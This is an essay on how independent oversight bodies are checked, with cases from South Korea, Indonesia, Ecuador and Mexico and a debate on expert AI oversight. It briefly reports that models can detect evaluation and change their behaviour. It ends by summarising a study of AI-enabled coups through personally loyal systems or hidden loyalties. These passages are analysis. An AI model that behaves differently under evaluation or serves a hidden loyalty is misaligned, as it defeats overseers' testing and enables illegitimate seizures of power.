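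The suspension procedure should also change. President Cyril Ramaphosa suspended Mkhwebane in June 2022, shortly after she started investigating him over a theft of foreign currency from his game farm. A High Court found that his conflict of interest had tainted the suspension, but the Constitutional Court disagreed and upheld it. Mkhwebane's deputy took over, cleared Ramaphosa in 2023, and became Public Protector later that year. The deputy may have been right to clear him, and the evidence against Mkhwebane was strong. But a president should not be able to suspend the person investigating him, however good the grounds, and a panel of judges could easily make that decision instead.

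### South Korea: who may audit the election commission

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers into the National Election Commission, whose elections he suspected were rigged. The National Assembly overturned the decree within hours. The commission also had a real scandal over hiring. The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, had spent months examining how officials' relatives had got jobs there, and it sought discipline for 32 current and former staff, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection Releases Results Before Constitutional Court Ruling*.

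On 27 February 2025, all eight sitting judges of South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled that the Board of Audit and Inspection's audit of the National Election Commission was unconstitutional. The board is part of the executive, and the constitution makes the commission independent of the executive. The judges told the commission to use its own internal audits to dispel suspicions of wrongdoing, as The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Not Subject to Board of Audit and Inspection's Duty Inspection* reports.

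The judges had good reason to keep the president's auditor out. A government that believed, or pretended to believe, that the commission rigged elections could have used an inspection of the commission's hiring to get at its files and frighten its staff. But internal audit is a weak response to a scandal in which the commission's own managers had favoured their relatives. The ruling may also help some officials escape punishment. The Herald Business reported in 2026 that another court had refused to let the unlawful audit suspend a limitation period. The National Assembly can still question the commission and prosecutors can still charge its officials, but neither does the routine checking that reveals a pattern of favours.

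The problem is whom the auditor answers to, more than outside audit itself. South Africa's Auditor-General, who is independent of the government, audits the other Chapter 9 bodies, and a parliamentary committee appoints a private firm to audit the Auditor-General. South Korea could similarly move its auditor out of the executive, or create a separate auditor for independent bodies. Either change would allow an outside audit of how election officials are hired without giving the president a way to influence the election commission.

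In December 2024 South Korea's opposition-controlled Assembly impeached Choe Jae-hae, chairman of the state audit agency, over an allegedly poor review of irregularities in the relocation of the presidential office (The Korea Times, *Court to rule on state auditor's impeachment Thursday*, 2025). The Constitutional Court reinstated him in March. In April it removed President Yoon, 111 days after his case was filed (U.S.-Asia Law Institute, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). South Africa's parliament took almost four years to remove Mkhwebane. The Korean process was probably quicker and fairer because the Assembly brings the charges and the court decides them. But an impeached official is suspended until the court rules, so an Assembly majority could keep Choe out of office for three months on charges that failed.

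### Indonesia: a supervisory board with a veto

Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) began work in 2003 and won convictions against ministers, governors and a former speaker of parliament. Critics reasonably objected that it tapped phones without a judge's warrant and had no power to drop a case once it had formally named a suspect. In September 2019 parliament amended the law governing the KPK in twelve days, which helped set off the largest student protests in two decades. The amendment's supporters in parliament presented it as accountability, although the KPK had prosecuted many of their colleagues.

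The amended law set up a five-member supervisory board and required investigators to obtain its written permission before they tapped phones, searched premises or seized evidence. President Joko Widodo chose the first members himself. This was control by Bovens's definition, because the board could stop an investigation before the investigators had done anything to judge. If parliament had mainly wanted to protect suspects' rights, it could have required warrants from ordinary judges, whom the president does not pick to approve such requests.

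The KPK caught suspects in 30 sting operations in 2018 but carried out only 7 in 2020. The pandemic surely accounts for some of the fall, and the board was only one of several changes. The same law placed the KPK within the executive and made its staff civil servants. In 2021 the KPK dismissed 57 employees, including some of its best-known investigators, after a test of loyalty to the state that many Indonesians considered a pretext.

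In May 2021 the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement for the board's permission. Investigators now only have to notify the board, which can no longer veto their actions but can still hold them to account by examining what they did. The ruling left the KPK inside the executive.

The Indonesian board's veto made it harder to pursue a case, but a veto in Hong Kong makes it harder to bury one. Hong Kong's anti-corruption commission, which Indonesians studied when they designed the KPK, needs an outside committee's agreement before it closes an investigation. Hong Kong's leader appoints the committee, so it is hardly independent of the government. Still, for a body most likely to fail by giving in to powerful people, Hong Kong's rule guards against the greater danger.

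The board that supervises Indonesia's anti-corruption commission, the KPK, was more useful once it could only judge conduct afterwards. In December 2023 it found that the KPK's chairman, Firli Bahuri, had seriously breached the ethics code through his contacts with a minister under investigation, and told him to resign. Police had already named him as a suspect in the extortion of the same minister, which he denied. The president dismissed him within days of the board's decision.

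## Electing the overseers or giving the task to citizens

Indonesia's president picked the first members of the board that supervised the KPK, and in most countries politicians have similar influence over whoever checks an independent body. Letting voters elect the overseers would seem to remove that influence and answer the objection that nobody voted for them. Pennsylvania, Ecuador and Mexico have tried some form of this.

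### Pennsylvania's Council of Censors

Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 gave most power to a single-chamber assembly and created an elected Council of Censors to review what the assembly and the executive had done. Every seven years each county and the city of Philadelphia elected two censors, who sat for a year. They asked whether anyone in government had broken the constitution and whether officials had raised and spent taxes properly. They could demand papers, censure officials, order impeachments and recommend the repeal of laws, but could not annul them. According to CSAC (2023), a research centre on the American constitution, only the censors could propose amendments, and they needed a two-thirds vote to call a convention to consider them.

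The only Council that Pennsylvania elected met between November 1783 and September 1784. It did part of its job well, finding that the assembly had passed many bills without first printing them for the public, a step the constitution required, and had decided cases that belonged to the courts. James Madison used these findings in *The Federalist* No. 48 (1788) as evidence that legislatures tend to take over the work of the other branches.

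However, the censors came from two parties that had been fighting over the constitution since 1776. The Republicans, unrelated to the modern party, wanted a second chamber and a stronger executive, and the Constitutionalists wanted neither. The Republicans at first had a majority but not the two thirds needed to call a convention. After a recess, new members and better attendance gave the Constitutionalists a majority, and they voted against calling one. Madison complained in Federalist No. 50 that the same names appeared on opposite sides in nearly every vote. He also noted that several censors had held office during the years under review. Frederick Muhlenberg, whom the censors unanimously chose as their president, had been speaker of the assembly.

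In 1789, a year before the next censors were due, the assembly called a convention itself. According to POWER Library's *About This Collection*, it ignored the procedure in the constitution. The constitution of 1790 left out the Council of Censors.

Election produced overseers with the same loyalties as the people they oversaw. The censors also controlled any change to the constitution, which made this worse because a finding that the assembly had misbehaved became an argument for or against the whole system. Vermont copied the Council in 1777 and kept it until 1870, and several of its censors' proposals became amendments. Elected review can therefore last, although Vermont's censors were better at suggesting reforms than at restraining governments.

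### Ecuador's Council of Citizen Participation

Ecuador's 2008 constitution set up a seven-member Council of Citizen Participation and Social Control to choose other overseers, including the prosecutor general, the comptroller, the ombudsman and the members of the electoral council. President Daniel Noboa says the council appoints 77 officials in total. The drafters wanted to take these appointments away from the legislature.

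| | Members chosen by competition, 2010–2018 | Members chosen by popular vote, since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| How they won their seats | Exams and scored qualifications, in a contest run by the electoral council | A national vote, with separate ballots for men, women, and Indigenous and other groups |
| Politics at the time | Rafael Correa's party dominated until 2017 | Several presidents, often without a majority |
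| Main complaint | Jobs went to people close to the government | Removals of members and appointments years late |
| Outcome | Voters ended the members' terms in a 2018 referendum | The Council still exists, and its new members take office in May 2027 |

In the first period the Council chose the electoral council, which then ran the contest for seats on the Council. This was the kind of circle Hurwicz described, but people friendly to the government held both positions. According to a press report reproduced by UPR Info (2018), the leading candidates for the electoral council that would run the 2013 election included a former minister's adviser and a former water secretary. Alberto Acosta, who had presided over the assembly that wrote the constitution, said the system was meant to make these bodies independent but was producing officials close to the regime. In a thesis on the Council, Seraquive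 concludes that it allowed power to concentrate in the executive. Some of this may have happened without outright cheating, because a contest that awards points for experience in public administration will favour people whom the government has already employed.

Popular election gave the Council some independence from the president. In February 2023 several allies of Correa won seats while his opponent Guillermo Lasso was in office. But members have rarely stayed in office long. In August 2019 the National Assembly removed four of the first seven elected councillors, about two months after they started work. El Comercio's *Con la destitución de David Rosero, ¿aún le quedan consejeros suplentes?* names seven members of the Council elected in 2023 who have since lost their posts in the same way. The Assembly removed the latest, David Rosero, in October 2026 over an alleged meeting with a candidate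 for prosecutor general, which he denied. The electoral tribunal had earlier removed the pro-Correa members, according to Primicias' *Consejo de Participación*, although the Council is supposed to choose that tribunal's judges.

The Council's failure to make appointments has probably done more harm than bad appointments would have. Teleamazonas' *6 procesos de selección de autoridades que siguen pendientes en el Cpccs* (2026) reports that all five members of the electoral council took office in 2018 and have stayed on after their terms expired, because the Council never finished choosing their successors. In 2026 these officials, whom a working Council would have replaced, moved the local elections forward from February 2027 to November 2026, citing the risk of bad weather from El Niño. Whatever their motives, the new date kept Correa's party, the main opposition, off the ballot, because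 it had received a nine-month suspension less than a month earlier during a money-laundering investigation (Gazeta News' *Equador* (2026)).

Ecuadorians elected the next Council on 29 November 2026. Voting is compulsory for most adults, so people who did not care about the Council still had to cast ballots. In the preliminary results only about 47 or 48 per cent of the votes were valid, and the rest were blank or spoiled, according to Ecuadorinmediato's *Votos nulos y blancos reflejan el rechazo a las candidaturas del CPCCS* (2026). Former president Osvaldo Hurtado had urged people to spoil their ballots as a protest against the Council's powers. The protest had little chance of cancelling the election, because each voter could choose three candidates on the two main ballots, but a spoiled ballot counted only once. Teleamazonas' *¿Qué pasa si gana el nulo en las elecciones de autoridades?*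 (2026) gives the example of 100 voters of whom 70 spoil their ballots. The other 30 can still cast 90 valid votes, which outnumber the 70 spoiled ones, so the election stands. The third ballot had only one candidate, so each voter could cast at most one valid vote on it.

No party won an automatic majority on the new Council, though Noboa's side may be able to form a coalition (La República EC, *Nuevo CPCCS en Ecuador*, 2026). Noboa wants to move the appointments to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court conditionally approved his referendum question in March 2026, but by July he had still not issued the decree to call the vote (Romero Páez, *Con cuenta regresiva, pregunta sobre restarle facultad al CPCCS sigue sin decreto*, 2026). He had lost all four questions in a referendum the previous November, which may explain the delay. The Council received his shortlist for state attorney on 4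 December, so it is still making appointments.

Comparing the two periods cannot isolate the effect of electing the Council, because the political situation also changed. Competition might have worked better without a dominant party, and an elected Council might have obeyed Correa at the height of his popularity.

### Mexico elects its judges

On 1 June 2025 Mexicans voted for more than 2,600 judges, including the whole Supreme Court. Morena and its allies had amended the constitution the previous September to allow this. López Obrador argued that judges were a privileged and often corrupt group who answered to nobody, and that citizens should elect them as they do the president and Congress. The old method was also political, since the president nominated Supreme Court judges and the Senate approved them.

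About 13 per cent of registered voters took part in Mexico's 2025 judicial election, compared with about 61 per cent in the presidential election a year earlier. Voters had to choose nine Supreme Court judges from 64 candidates, most of whom they had never heard of, and parties could not legally campaign. Roughly a fifth of the votes for the Court were blank or spoiled. Before the election, people circulated folded crib sheets, known as *acordeones* (accordions), which listed the numbers of candidates to copy onto the ballot. All nine winners appeared on them. Morena, the governing party, denied responsibility.

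Three of the nine winners were sitting judges whom López Obrador had put on the Court, and another had been his legal counsel. Hugo Aguilar, an Indigenous lawyer who won the most votes and became the Court's president, had worked at the government's institute for Indigenous peoples. The three sitting judges were well known and might have won anyway, but chance is a poor explanation for the other six names. The INE's council voted six to five to validate the result, and the electoral tribunal voted three to two against annulling it.

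The crib sheets mattered because voters had so little other information. If parties may not campaign openly and voters know nothing about the candidates, whoever can distribute a list has a large advantage, and a governing party usually has the best network for distributing one. Screening helped Morena too. Each branch was supposed to run a committee to select candidates, but the judiciary's stopped work during a legal dispute, and Morena controlled the other two branches. The election also let Morena replace the whole Court at once instead of waiting for vacancies, as the old system would have required.

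### Roznai on the people as an institution

The Israeli constitutional lawyer Yaniv Roznai proposes a more direct role for citizens. In *We the Fourth Branch?* (2025), he argues that the people can act as an institution protecting democracy when they block a government's attack on it. They can do so through mass protest or in referendums, as Kenyans did in 2005 when they rejected a constitution that would have entrenched the president's powers.

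Roznai's main example is the Israeli protests of 2023. The government had 64 of the 120 seats in parliament and faced no second chamber or presidential veto, so without the protests it could have quickly passed its whole plan for the courts. Roznai, who advised Israel's president on a compromise, observes that the two most influential groups were military reservists and technology companies. Some 500 pilots said they would stop volunteering for duty, and high-tech firms account for more than half of Israel's exports.

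This explains the protesters' success but weakens their claim to be the people. A pilot or an investor could put far more pressure on the government than a shop assistant could, and the protests gave little weight to the voters who had elected the coalition. Roznai admits that a protest movement has no special expertise, answers to nobody and risks manipulation by its donors, and that Israel may be unusual. His argument works best for protest in emergencies, because a crowd can stop a bad law but cannot audit a commission or choose its members.

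Referendums treat voters equally, though governments usually write the question. Voters sometimes reject what the government proposes, as Ecuadorians did in February 2023 with Lasso's proposal to take the power to make appointments away from the Council.

### Choosing citizens by lot

A randomly selected panel can look at a question more closely than a crowd or an electorate, because a few dozen people can spend days on it. Ecuador already uses a limited version, in which the Council's selection committees combine five delegates from the branches of government with five citizens drawn by lot from applicants who meet set requirements. Noboa's proposal would reduce the citizens' share to two of nine members. The text in Corte Constitucional del Ecuador's *Dictamen 9-25-RC/26A* (2026) also requires every member to have at least the qualifications of the official the committee is choosing, so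 very few citizens could help select a prosecutor general.

A stronger version might have a panel of 60 citizens fill a seat on an electoral commission. The statistics office invites 20,000 randomly chosen adults and draws the panel from those who accept, matching the population by age, sex, region, education and past vote. Qualified people apply for the seat, and every party may submit evidence about them. The panel questions the applicants in public, votes in secret and needs 40 votes to appoint anyone. It then dissolves. After each election, a new panel hears complaints about the commission and publishes a report. If someone accuses a commissioner of serious misconduct, judges establish the facts and another panel decides whether to remove her, which also takes 40 votes.

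A party would find such a panel hard to capture. Suppose half the population supports the governing party and its supporters on the panel all vote for its candidate. The number of supporters on a truly random panel follows a binomial distribution with *n* = 60 and *p* = 0.5, and the chance of 40 or more is below 1 per cent. But usually only a minority of those invited volunteer. Britain's climate assembly in 2020 sent out 30,000 invitations and received fewer than 2,000 acceptances. If the party persuades its supporters to accept invitations and they make up 60 per cent of volunteers, the chance rises to about 18 per cent. Matching the panel to past votes is therefore essential.

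Experience with real assemblies is fairly encouraging. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 randomly chosen citizens to review its electoral system, in which every politician has a stake. After months of study they voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates. About 58 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum the next year, just short of the 60 per cent the government had required. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising abortion law in 2017, and 66 per cent of voters supported the change in 2018. Both assemblies only advised and voters made the final decision, so these cases don't show how well citizens would do if they had the power to decide.

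Michigan gives citizens binding power over redistricting. Its commission has 13 members drawn by lot from applicants, four from each main party and five from neither, and a map needs support from all three groups. In 2022 the party that won more votes for the legislature also won more seats, which had not happened in 2018 under the old map. But in December 2023 federal judges found that the commission had drawn 13 Detroit districts mainly on the basis of race. The commission, which had followed the advice of its own lawyers and experts, had to redraw them.

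This is a serious example of the low-information objection. The commissioners could not tell when their advisers were wrong, though they were neither stupid nor partisan. Choosing between applicants after public hearings is easier than drawing districts under voting-rights law, so panels should probably appoint and review officials and leave technical decisions to others.

Organisers can also steer a panel by choosing the experts, setting the agenda or recruiting the members. In 2018, organisers in Ireland discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through acquaintances instead of at random. They dropped the seven, but a government that wanted a friendly panel would not have investigated. The parties should therefore jointly choose the moderators, and opposition observers should watch the draw.

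Citizen panels are harder to hold accountable, because their members go home afterward and nobody can vote them out or dismiss them. Courts could annul a decision reached by bribery or an unfair procedure, but they could do little about a foolish one. Ancient Athens filled most offices by lot and examined each official's accounts at the end of his year, but a panel that votes once leaves little to examine. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that everyone outside the panel has to defer blindly to a few people whose reasons they may not share. An equal chance of selection is a form of equality, but it gives no say to citizens who are not selected. The objection is weaker when a panel appoints a commissioner than when it decides what the law should be, since the commissioner must still apply rules that elected representatives wrote.

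### What a vote can and cannot supply

Election makes an overseer independent of other politicians only if voters can judge the candidates without those politicians' help, which is easier for a single well-known office than for hundreds of judges. Even then, an elected overseer depends on the next vote. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon found in 2004 that elected trial judges in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their re-election approached. A prosecutor or electoral commissioner who has to campaign would have similar reasons to please the majority, which may be the group a guarantor has to restrain. A single long term removes that pressure, but voters then can't vote out an overseer who does the job badly.

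An elected overseer can better answer Waldron's losing citizen, who asks why these people should decide, but how much better depends on the size of the vote. In Mexico, Hugo Aguilar received about 6 million votes from an electorate of nearly 100 million, while Claudia Sheinbaum had won almost 36 million a year earlier. If his Court struck down one of her laws, she could reasonably claim the stronger mandate. The Court would have to defend its ruling by the quality of its reasons and the impartiality of its judges, and the way they were elected has made that impartiality harder to believe.

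## The objection that expert AI oversight amounts to rule by the knowledgeable

Mexican voters struggled to choose among 64 candidates for the Supreme Court, and most would find it even harder to pick people who can tell whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is dangerous. Few people can do this, and many of them work for the companies that build the systems. That scarcity is the best argument for an AI oversight branch, a hypothetical constitutional body that would be independent of the elected government and have power over how companies and the government build and use AI. Its members would hold office because of what they know, so critics can object that it would be an epistocracy, a system that gives extra political power to those who know more.

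### Brennan's right to competent rulers

The philosopher Jason Brennan openly defends epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016). He had made the main argument in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), which starts with three juries. One ignores the evidence, another relies on conspiracy theories, and the third convicts a defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust, even if most other juries did their job well. He concludes that nobody may use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, because of a decision made incompetently or by incompetent people.

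This principle applies to how people decide, whatever the result. A doctor who chooses a drug by reading the letters in a bowl of alphabet soup wrongs the patient even if the drug turns out to be the right one. Brennan applies it to police officers, judges, ministers and voters, who have little reason to inform themselves because one vote hardly ever changes the outcome. He would allow only citizens who pass a test to vote, and calls this less unjust than universal suffrage, though not fully just. *Against Democracy* also considers a council of people who have passed a demanding test and can veto laws but not make them. An AI oversight branch with power over elected governments would look much like that council.

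The argument has some force here. A minister who lets hospitals rely on an AI system without understanding how anyone tested it is a little like the doctor with the soup. But Brennan's principle also gives experts no right to decide if their tests are unreliable. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and that full access to their internal workings does not solve the problem.

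### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund gave the best-known reply in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006). To someone who claims power because of superior knowledge, he says, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) compares politics with medicine. A doctor knows more than the patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Even if one religion is true, its followers may not rule over people who sincerely doubt it. For the same reason, experts may not rule over people who can reasonably doubt that they know best.

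Estlund does think knowledge is relevant. A coin toss would give everyone an equal chance of getting their way, but nobody would accept it for making laws. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer and everyone can see that they do. An expert body could have this kind of authority if citizens who disagree about AI could all accept its procedures.

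Brennan agrees that expertise alone gives nobody authority. On the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he writes that his sister-in-law, a dietitian, knows better than he does what he should eat but may not force him to eat it. He relies on a weaker claim, that incompetence disqualifies people from power. This claim works better for voters than for AI oversight. If a test excluded a fifth of the electorate, the other four fifths would share power equally, and nobody would have become boss by being an expert. But if ignorance of AI disqualified ministers, legislators and ordinary judges, power would pass to a small group of specialists. Somebody would then have to justify giving power to that group, which Brennan wanted to avoid.

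Estlund concedes, in a passage Brennan quotes, that handing the right issues to the right experts would improve decisions. He sees the difficulty as "knowing, and publicly justifying, which experts to rely on for which issues". This is especially hard with AI, where the relevant expert might be an engineer who trains models, a biologist who knows what a terrorist would need, or a lawyer who studies discrimination. Each would draw attention to a different harm, so choosing the experts partly decides which harms count.

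Estlund also argues that under majority rule a citizen who loses a vote is subject to the majority only in that case, whereas an epistocracy subjects some people permanently to others. Landa and Pevnick (2019) object that this argument defends direct democracy better than it defends representative government. They have a point, since legislators also rule everyone else between elections. The remaining difference is that voters can replace legislators. An AI body whose members serve fixed terms, and which parliament can overrule, is not much more troubling than a legislature in this respect. A body whose members chose their own successors, and whose powers only a two-thirds majority could change, would come close to the permanent subjection Estlund describes.

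### Citizens choose the aims and experts the means

Thomas Christiano's *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015) offers a way to use experts without letting them rule. He argues that citizens are "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's aims and how to trade them off when they conflict, and the rest of the system faithfully pursues those aims. He does not deny that some people may have better moral judgement than others, but he argues that there is no public standard for identifying them. Giving some people more say would therefore publicly favour their interests.

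Christiano's original theory did not require citizens to know whether experts were pursuing the citizens' aims. He now accepts that citizens need reasonable grounds for confidence that experts are doing so. They can have these grounds without becoming experts themselves if rival parties, journalists and scientists raise the alarm when a policy rests on bad science. This safeguard is weak for AI because few outside scientists can examine an unreleased model. Economists can check a central bank's forecast against public statistics, but university researchers usually cannot repeat a company's safety tests.

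Aims and means are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. On Christiano's account, experts may filter out aims that are incompatible with scientific findings. *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković 2015) adds that people decide differently when the same options are described in different words. A committee might approve a model that is "99.9 per cent safe" and reject one with "a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster". Whoever summarises the options can influence the choice of aims without changing any facts.

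Cristina Lafont's objection to blind deference helps show where experts' authority should end. Her *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) calls deference blind when a citizen has no reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make after considering the relevant information. Someone who knows no biology can therefore sensibly trust a laboratory to test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a virus, without deferring blindly, because she would want the same question answered accurately. She has much less reason to expect the laboratory to weigh the danger against the benefits as she would.

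Lafont also denies that consent makes blind deference democratic. Citizens who authorised a dictator would not live in a democracy even if they could withdraw the authorisation later. A statute that told experts to ban whatever they considered too risky would therefore fail her test, even if an elected parliament had passed it. But she also says that expecting people simply to defer to the majority is just as blind, so returning the decision to parliament would not fully satisfy her either. She wants those who decide to justify their choice to the people who lose, and the losers to be able to reopen the question. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), she agrees with Mouffe that technocratic rule has fed populism.

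### Whether a model is safe enough to release

Suppose an oversight body has to decide whether a company may release a new model. Everyone agrees that doctors' use of the model would save five lives a year, but it might also help someone carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. If release adds a probability *p* of such an attack each year, the expected loss is 1,000*p* lives a year. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the model saves five lives a year for an expected loss of one.

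This does not yet show that the body should approve it. Many people think it worse to lose 1,000 lives at once than one at a time, or worse to endanger strangers than to leave patients without a better treatment. If a death in an attack counts *w* times as much as a life that doctors save, release is justified only if 5 > 1,000*pw*, which here means *w* must be below five. No test can measure *w*, though better tests can narrow the estimate of *p*.

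Sometimes the facts settle the matter anyway. If every expert put *p* at 1 in 10,000 or less, only someone who set *w* at 50 or more would have reason to object. If they all put it at 1 in 100, the expected loss would be ten lives, and the body should refuse even if it counted all deaths equally. In between, the decision depends on a judgement about *w* that experts have no special right to make.

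It also matters who gains and who suffers from a mistake. The company profits from a release and patients benefit, but the victims of an attack may have had no use for the model and may live in a country that had no say. If the body wrongly refuses, patients die of diseases the model would have caught, and nobody can identify them. Regulators of older technologies have faced the same question. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, suggested limits on the yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when others impose the risk on them. The tenfold difference is a moral judgement, which anyone could challenge because the regulator published it.

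Measurement involves value judgements as well. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. People who test AI have to decide how many failed attempts are enough to conclude that a model cannot help an attacker. A stricter standard will pass fewer dangerous models but hold back more harmless ones.

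Christiano's division breaks down further if experts disagree widely about *p*. If Parliament fixed *w* at three, the model above would pass with *p* at 1 in 1,000 but fail at 1 in 500, so whoever picks the estimate makes the decision. Engineers can count how often a type of pump has failed, but nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters.

Informed people's forecasts about AI differed widely in 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, in 2050 if it arrives this century. In July, the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 per cent chance that AI would build its own successor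 without human involvement by the end of 2028. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because the institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These dates affect how much caution seems reasonable now, though none of them shows whether a particular model is safe. They also make it harder to justify publicly which experts should decide. *Against Epistocracy*, a critique of Brennan, argues more generally that experts also disagree and err, and that political knowledge often goes with dogmatism.

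Parliament can do something about this without understanding the science. It can set the tolerable level of risk and specify what the body must do when estimates conflict, such as use the most pessimistic figure that a quarter of the panel supports. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri 2024) would involve citizens more directly, through hearings and citizens' assemblies that help draft the principles companies must use in training their models. Those principles would have a better origin than ones a company chose itself, but a principle such as "avoid serious harm" would still leave *p* and *w* open.

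### Britain's institute and the EU's panel

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 without an act of Parliament. It belongs to the science and technology ministry. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". The government said the institute would concentrate on serious threats such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

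The institute's authority therefore comes from ministers, and Böckenförde's chain back to the voters is intact. An elected government decided which harms mattered, much as Christiano would want, though Parliament did not vote on the change. A minister who did not want to hear about a risk could just as easily drop it from the institute's work. The institute also cannot block a release. Companies let it test their models by agreement and then decide whether the risk is tolerable.

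The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives experts a more formal role. The European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 people, who must be independent of AI companies. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission may then demand information, test the model and eventually require the company to restrict or withdraw it, with fines for refusal. The panel only advises, and the Commission may decide to do nothing. However, the commissioners are also unelected, and are chosen by national governments and the European Parliament.

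The Act refers to risks with a "significant impact" but sets no tolerable probability. Under the code of practice that helps companies comply, signatories are expected to define their own criteria for acceptable risk, which the Commission's AI Office can then review. So in the EU, as in the UK, company experts are the first to answer the value question of how much risk is acceptable.

Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI, including the British institute and the EU Act, and judged that legitimacy and protection from arbitrary power were under strain more consistently than the means of correcting AI systems. One person made all the ratings, so they are hypotheses more than findings. The US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorised more than 1,250 AI medical devices by early 2025, received the top rating for accountability. Its advisory committees meet in public, and it can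 recall a product.

Drug regulators are the strongest counterexample to the charge of epistocracy, because their experts refuse products that people want, yet few voters regard those experts as rulers. But Congress wrote the standard that American drug regulators apply and can change it by ordinary statute. Patients who take a drug also usually accept its risks in the hope of getting better, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have accepted the risk of being attacked.

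### Staff and data from the companies

An oversight body can be formally independent and still depend on the industry for its staff. The first chair of Britain's taskforce, Ian Hogarth, had invested in AI companies and agreed to sell his holdings in those building the most general models. The institute later recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who had both worked at OpenAI. Such people know where to look for problems, and some leave companies because those problems worry them. But they may also share their former colleagues' assumptions, or hope to return to much higher salaries. The mission commitment that Tushnet warns of could also make them too cautious.

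Dependence on companies' data is harder to fix. Universities can train new evaluators, but only the companies have the unreleased models. If access is voluntary, a company can offer an early version, allow too little time or withhold its own test results, and a body that criticises it sharply may lose access. A legal right to inspect models would reduce this dependence and help the experts investigate, without letting them decide what level of risk the public should accept.

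Elected officials would still depend on experts if they kept decisions to themselves. A minister without public experts has to ask the companies, or lobbyists whom they pay. The relevant comparison is therefore often between experts who work for the public and experts who work for the seller. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) criticises the habit of treating audits and risk scores as proof that a system is acceptable, when people also ask what gives anyone the right to set its rules. A company's board would find that question at least as hard to answer as a public institute would.

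*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a trap that American government has faced since it began to regulate railways in 1887. It needs experts to govern complicated technology, but their expertise makes their decisions harder for anyone else to check. Caputo reads *Trump v. Slaughter* as an attempt to escape by giving power to a president whom voters can at least identify, which weakens the agencies just as advanced AI demands more of them. A president who can dismiss every expert may still approve a dangerous model because he does not understand their warnings.

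### When advice becomes rule

The powers an AI body might have differ mainly in who ends up deciding how much risk people must bear.

| Power | What an AI body could do | Who decides what risk is tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Report that a model helped testers to plan an attack | The company, unless elected officials step in |
| Investigate | Make a company or ministry open its system to tests | The same people, with better information |
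| Delay | Hold back a release for 60 days while tests continue | Elected officials, if they can act in that time |
| Enforce a limit set by parliament | Block a model that exceeds it | Parliament, except where the estimates conflict |
| Enforce a limit of its own | Block a model because it finds the risk unacceptable | The body |

Only the last power is clearly epistocratic, and how serious that is depends on whether parliament can reverse the decision by an ordinary vote. Paul Tucker's tests support this view, since he would not let unelected officials make big choices about values. Enforcing parliament's limit can turn into the last power if the limit is vague. If a statute forbids "unacceptable" risk, the experts who apply it will decide what the word means. A body that could use its own definition to stop the government from using AI in policing or defence would be choosing between security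 and liberty for everyone.

Advice can also become rule without any change in the law. *The expertocratic shortcut* criticises Lafont for overlooking scientists who expect politicians to accept the agenda they set. Overseers may defer without anyone asking them to. Caputo recalls that Justice John Paul Stevens, discussing a technical dispute over air pollution, admitted that when he got confused he went "with the agency". A confused minister will probably do the same with an AI panel, especially if she would be blamed for ignoring its advice but the panel would be blamed if that advice was wrong.

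The panel could reduce this danger by publishing its members' disagreements and separating its measurements from its recommendations. The minister should also have to give her own reasons whether she accepts or rejects the advice, because if she can only repeat the panel's conclusion, the panel has made the decision.

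## Who would check an AI oversight body with power over elected governments

Ministers may also misuse AI that does exactly what they want. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most serious reason for an oversight branch that could restrain an elected government. Anyone who has tried to seize power, or to keep it after losing an election, has needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. If AI systems could do most of their work, a leader would need the help of only a few people.

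Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A leader could order AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Someone could hide a loyalty inside a system, so that an army buys it without knowing whom it will obey. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for planning, weapons or hacking. That group might come from a company as easily as from a government.

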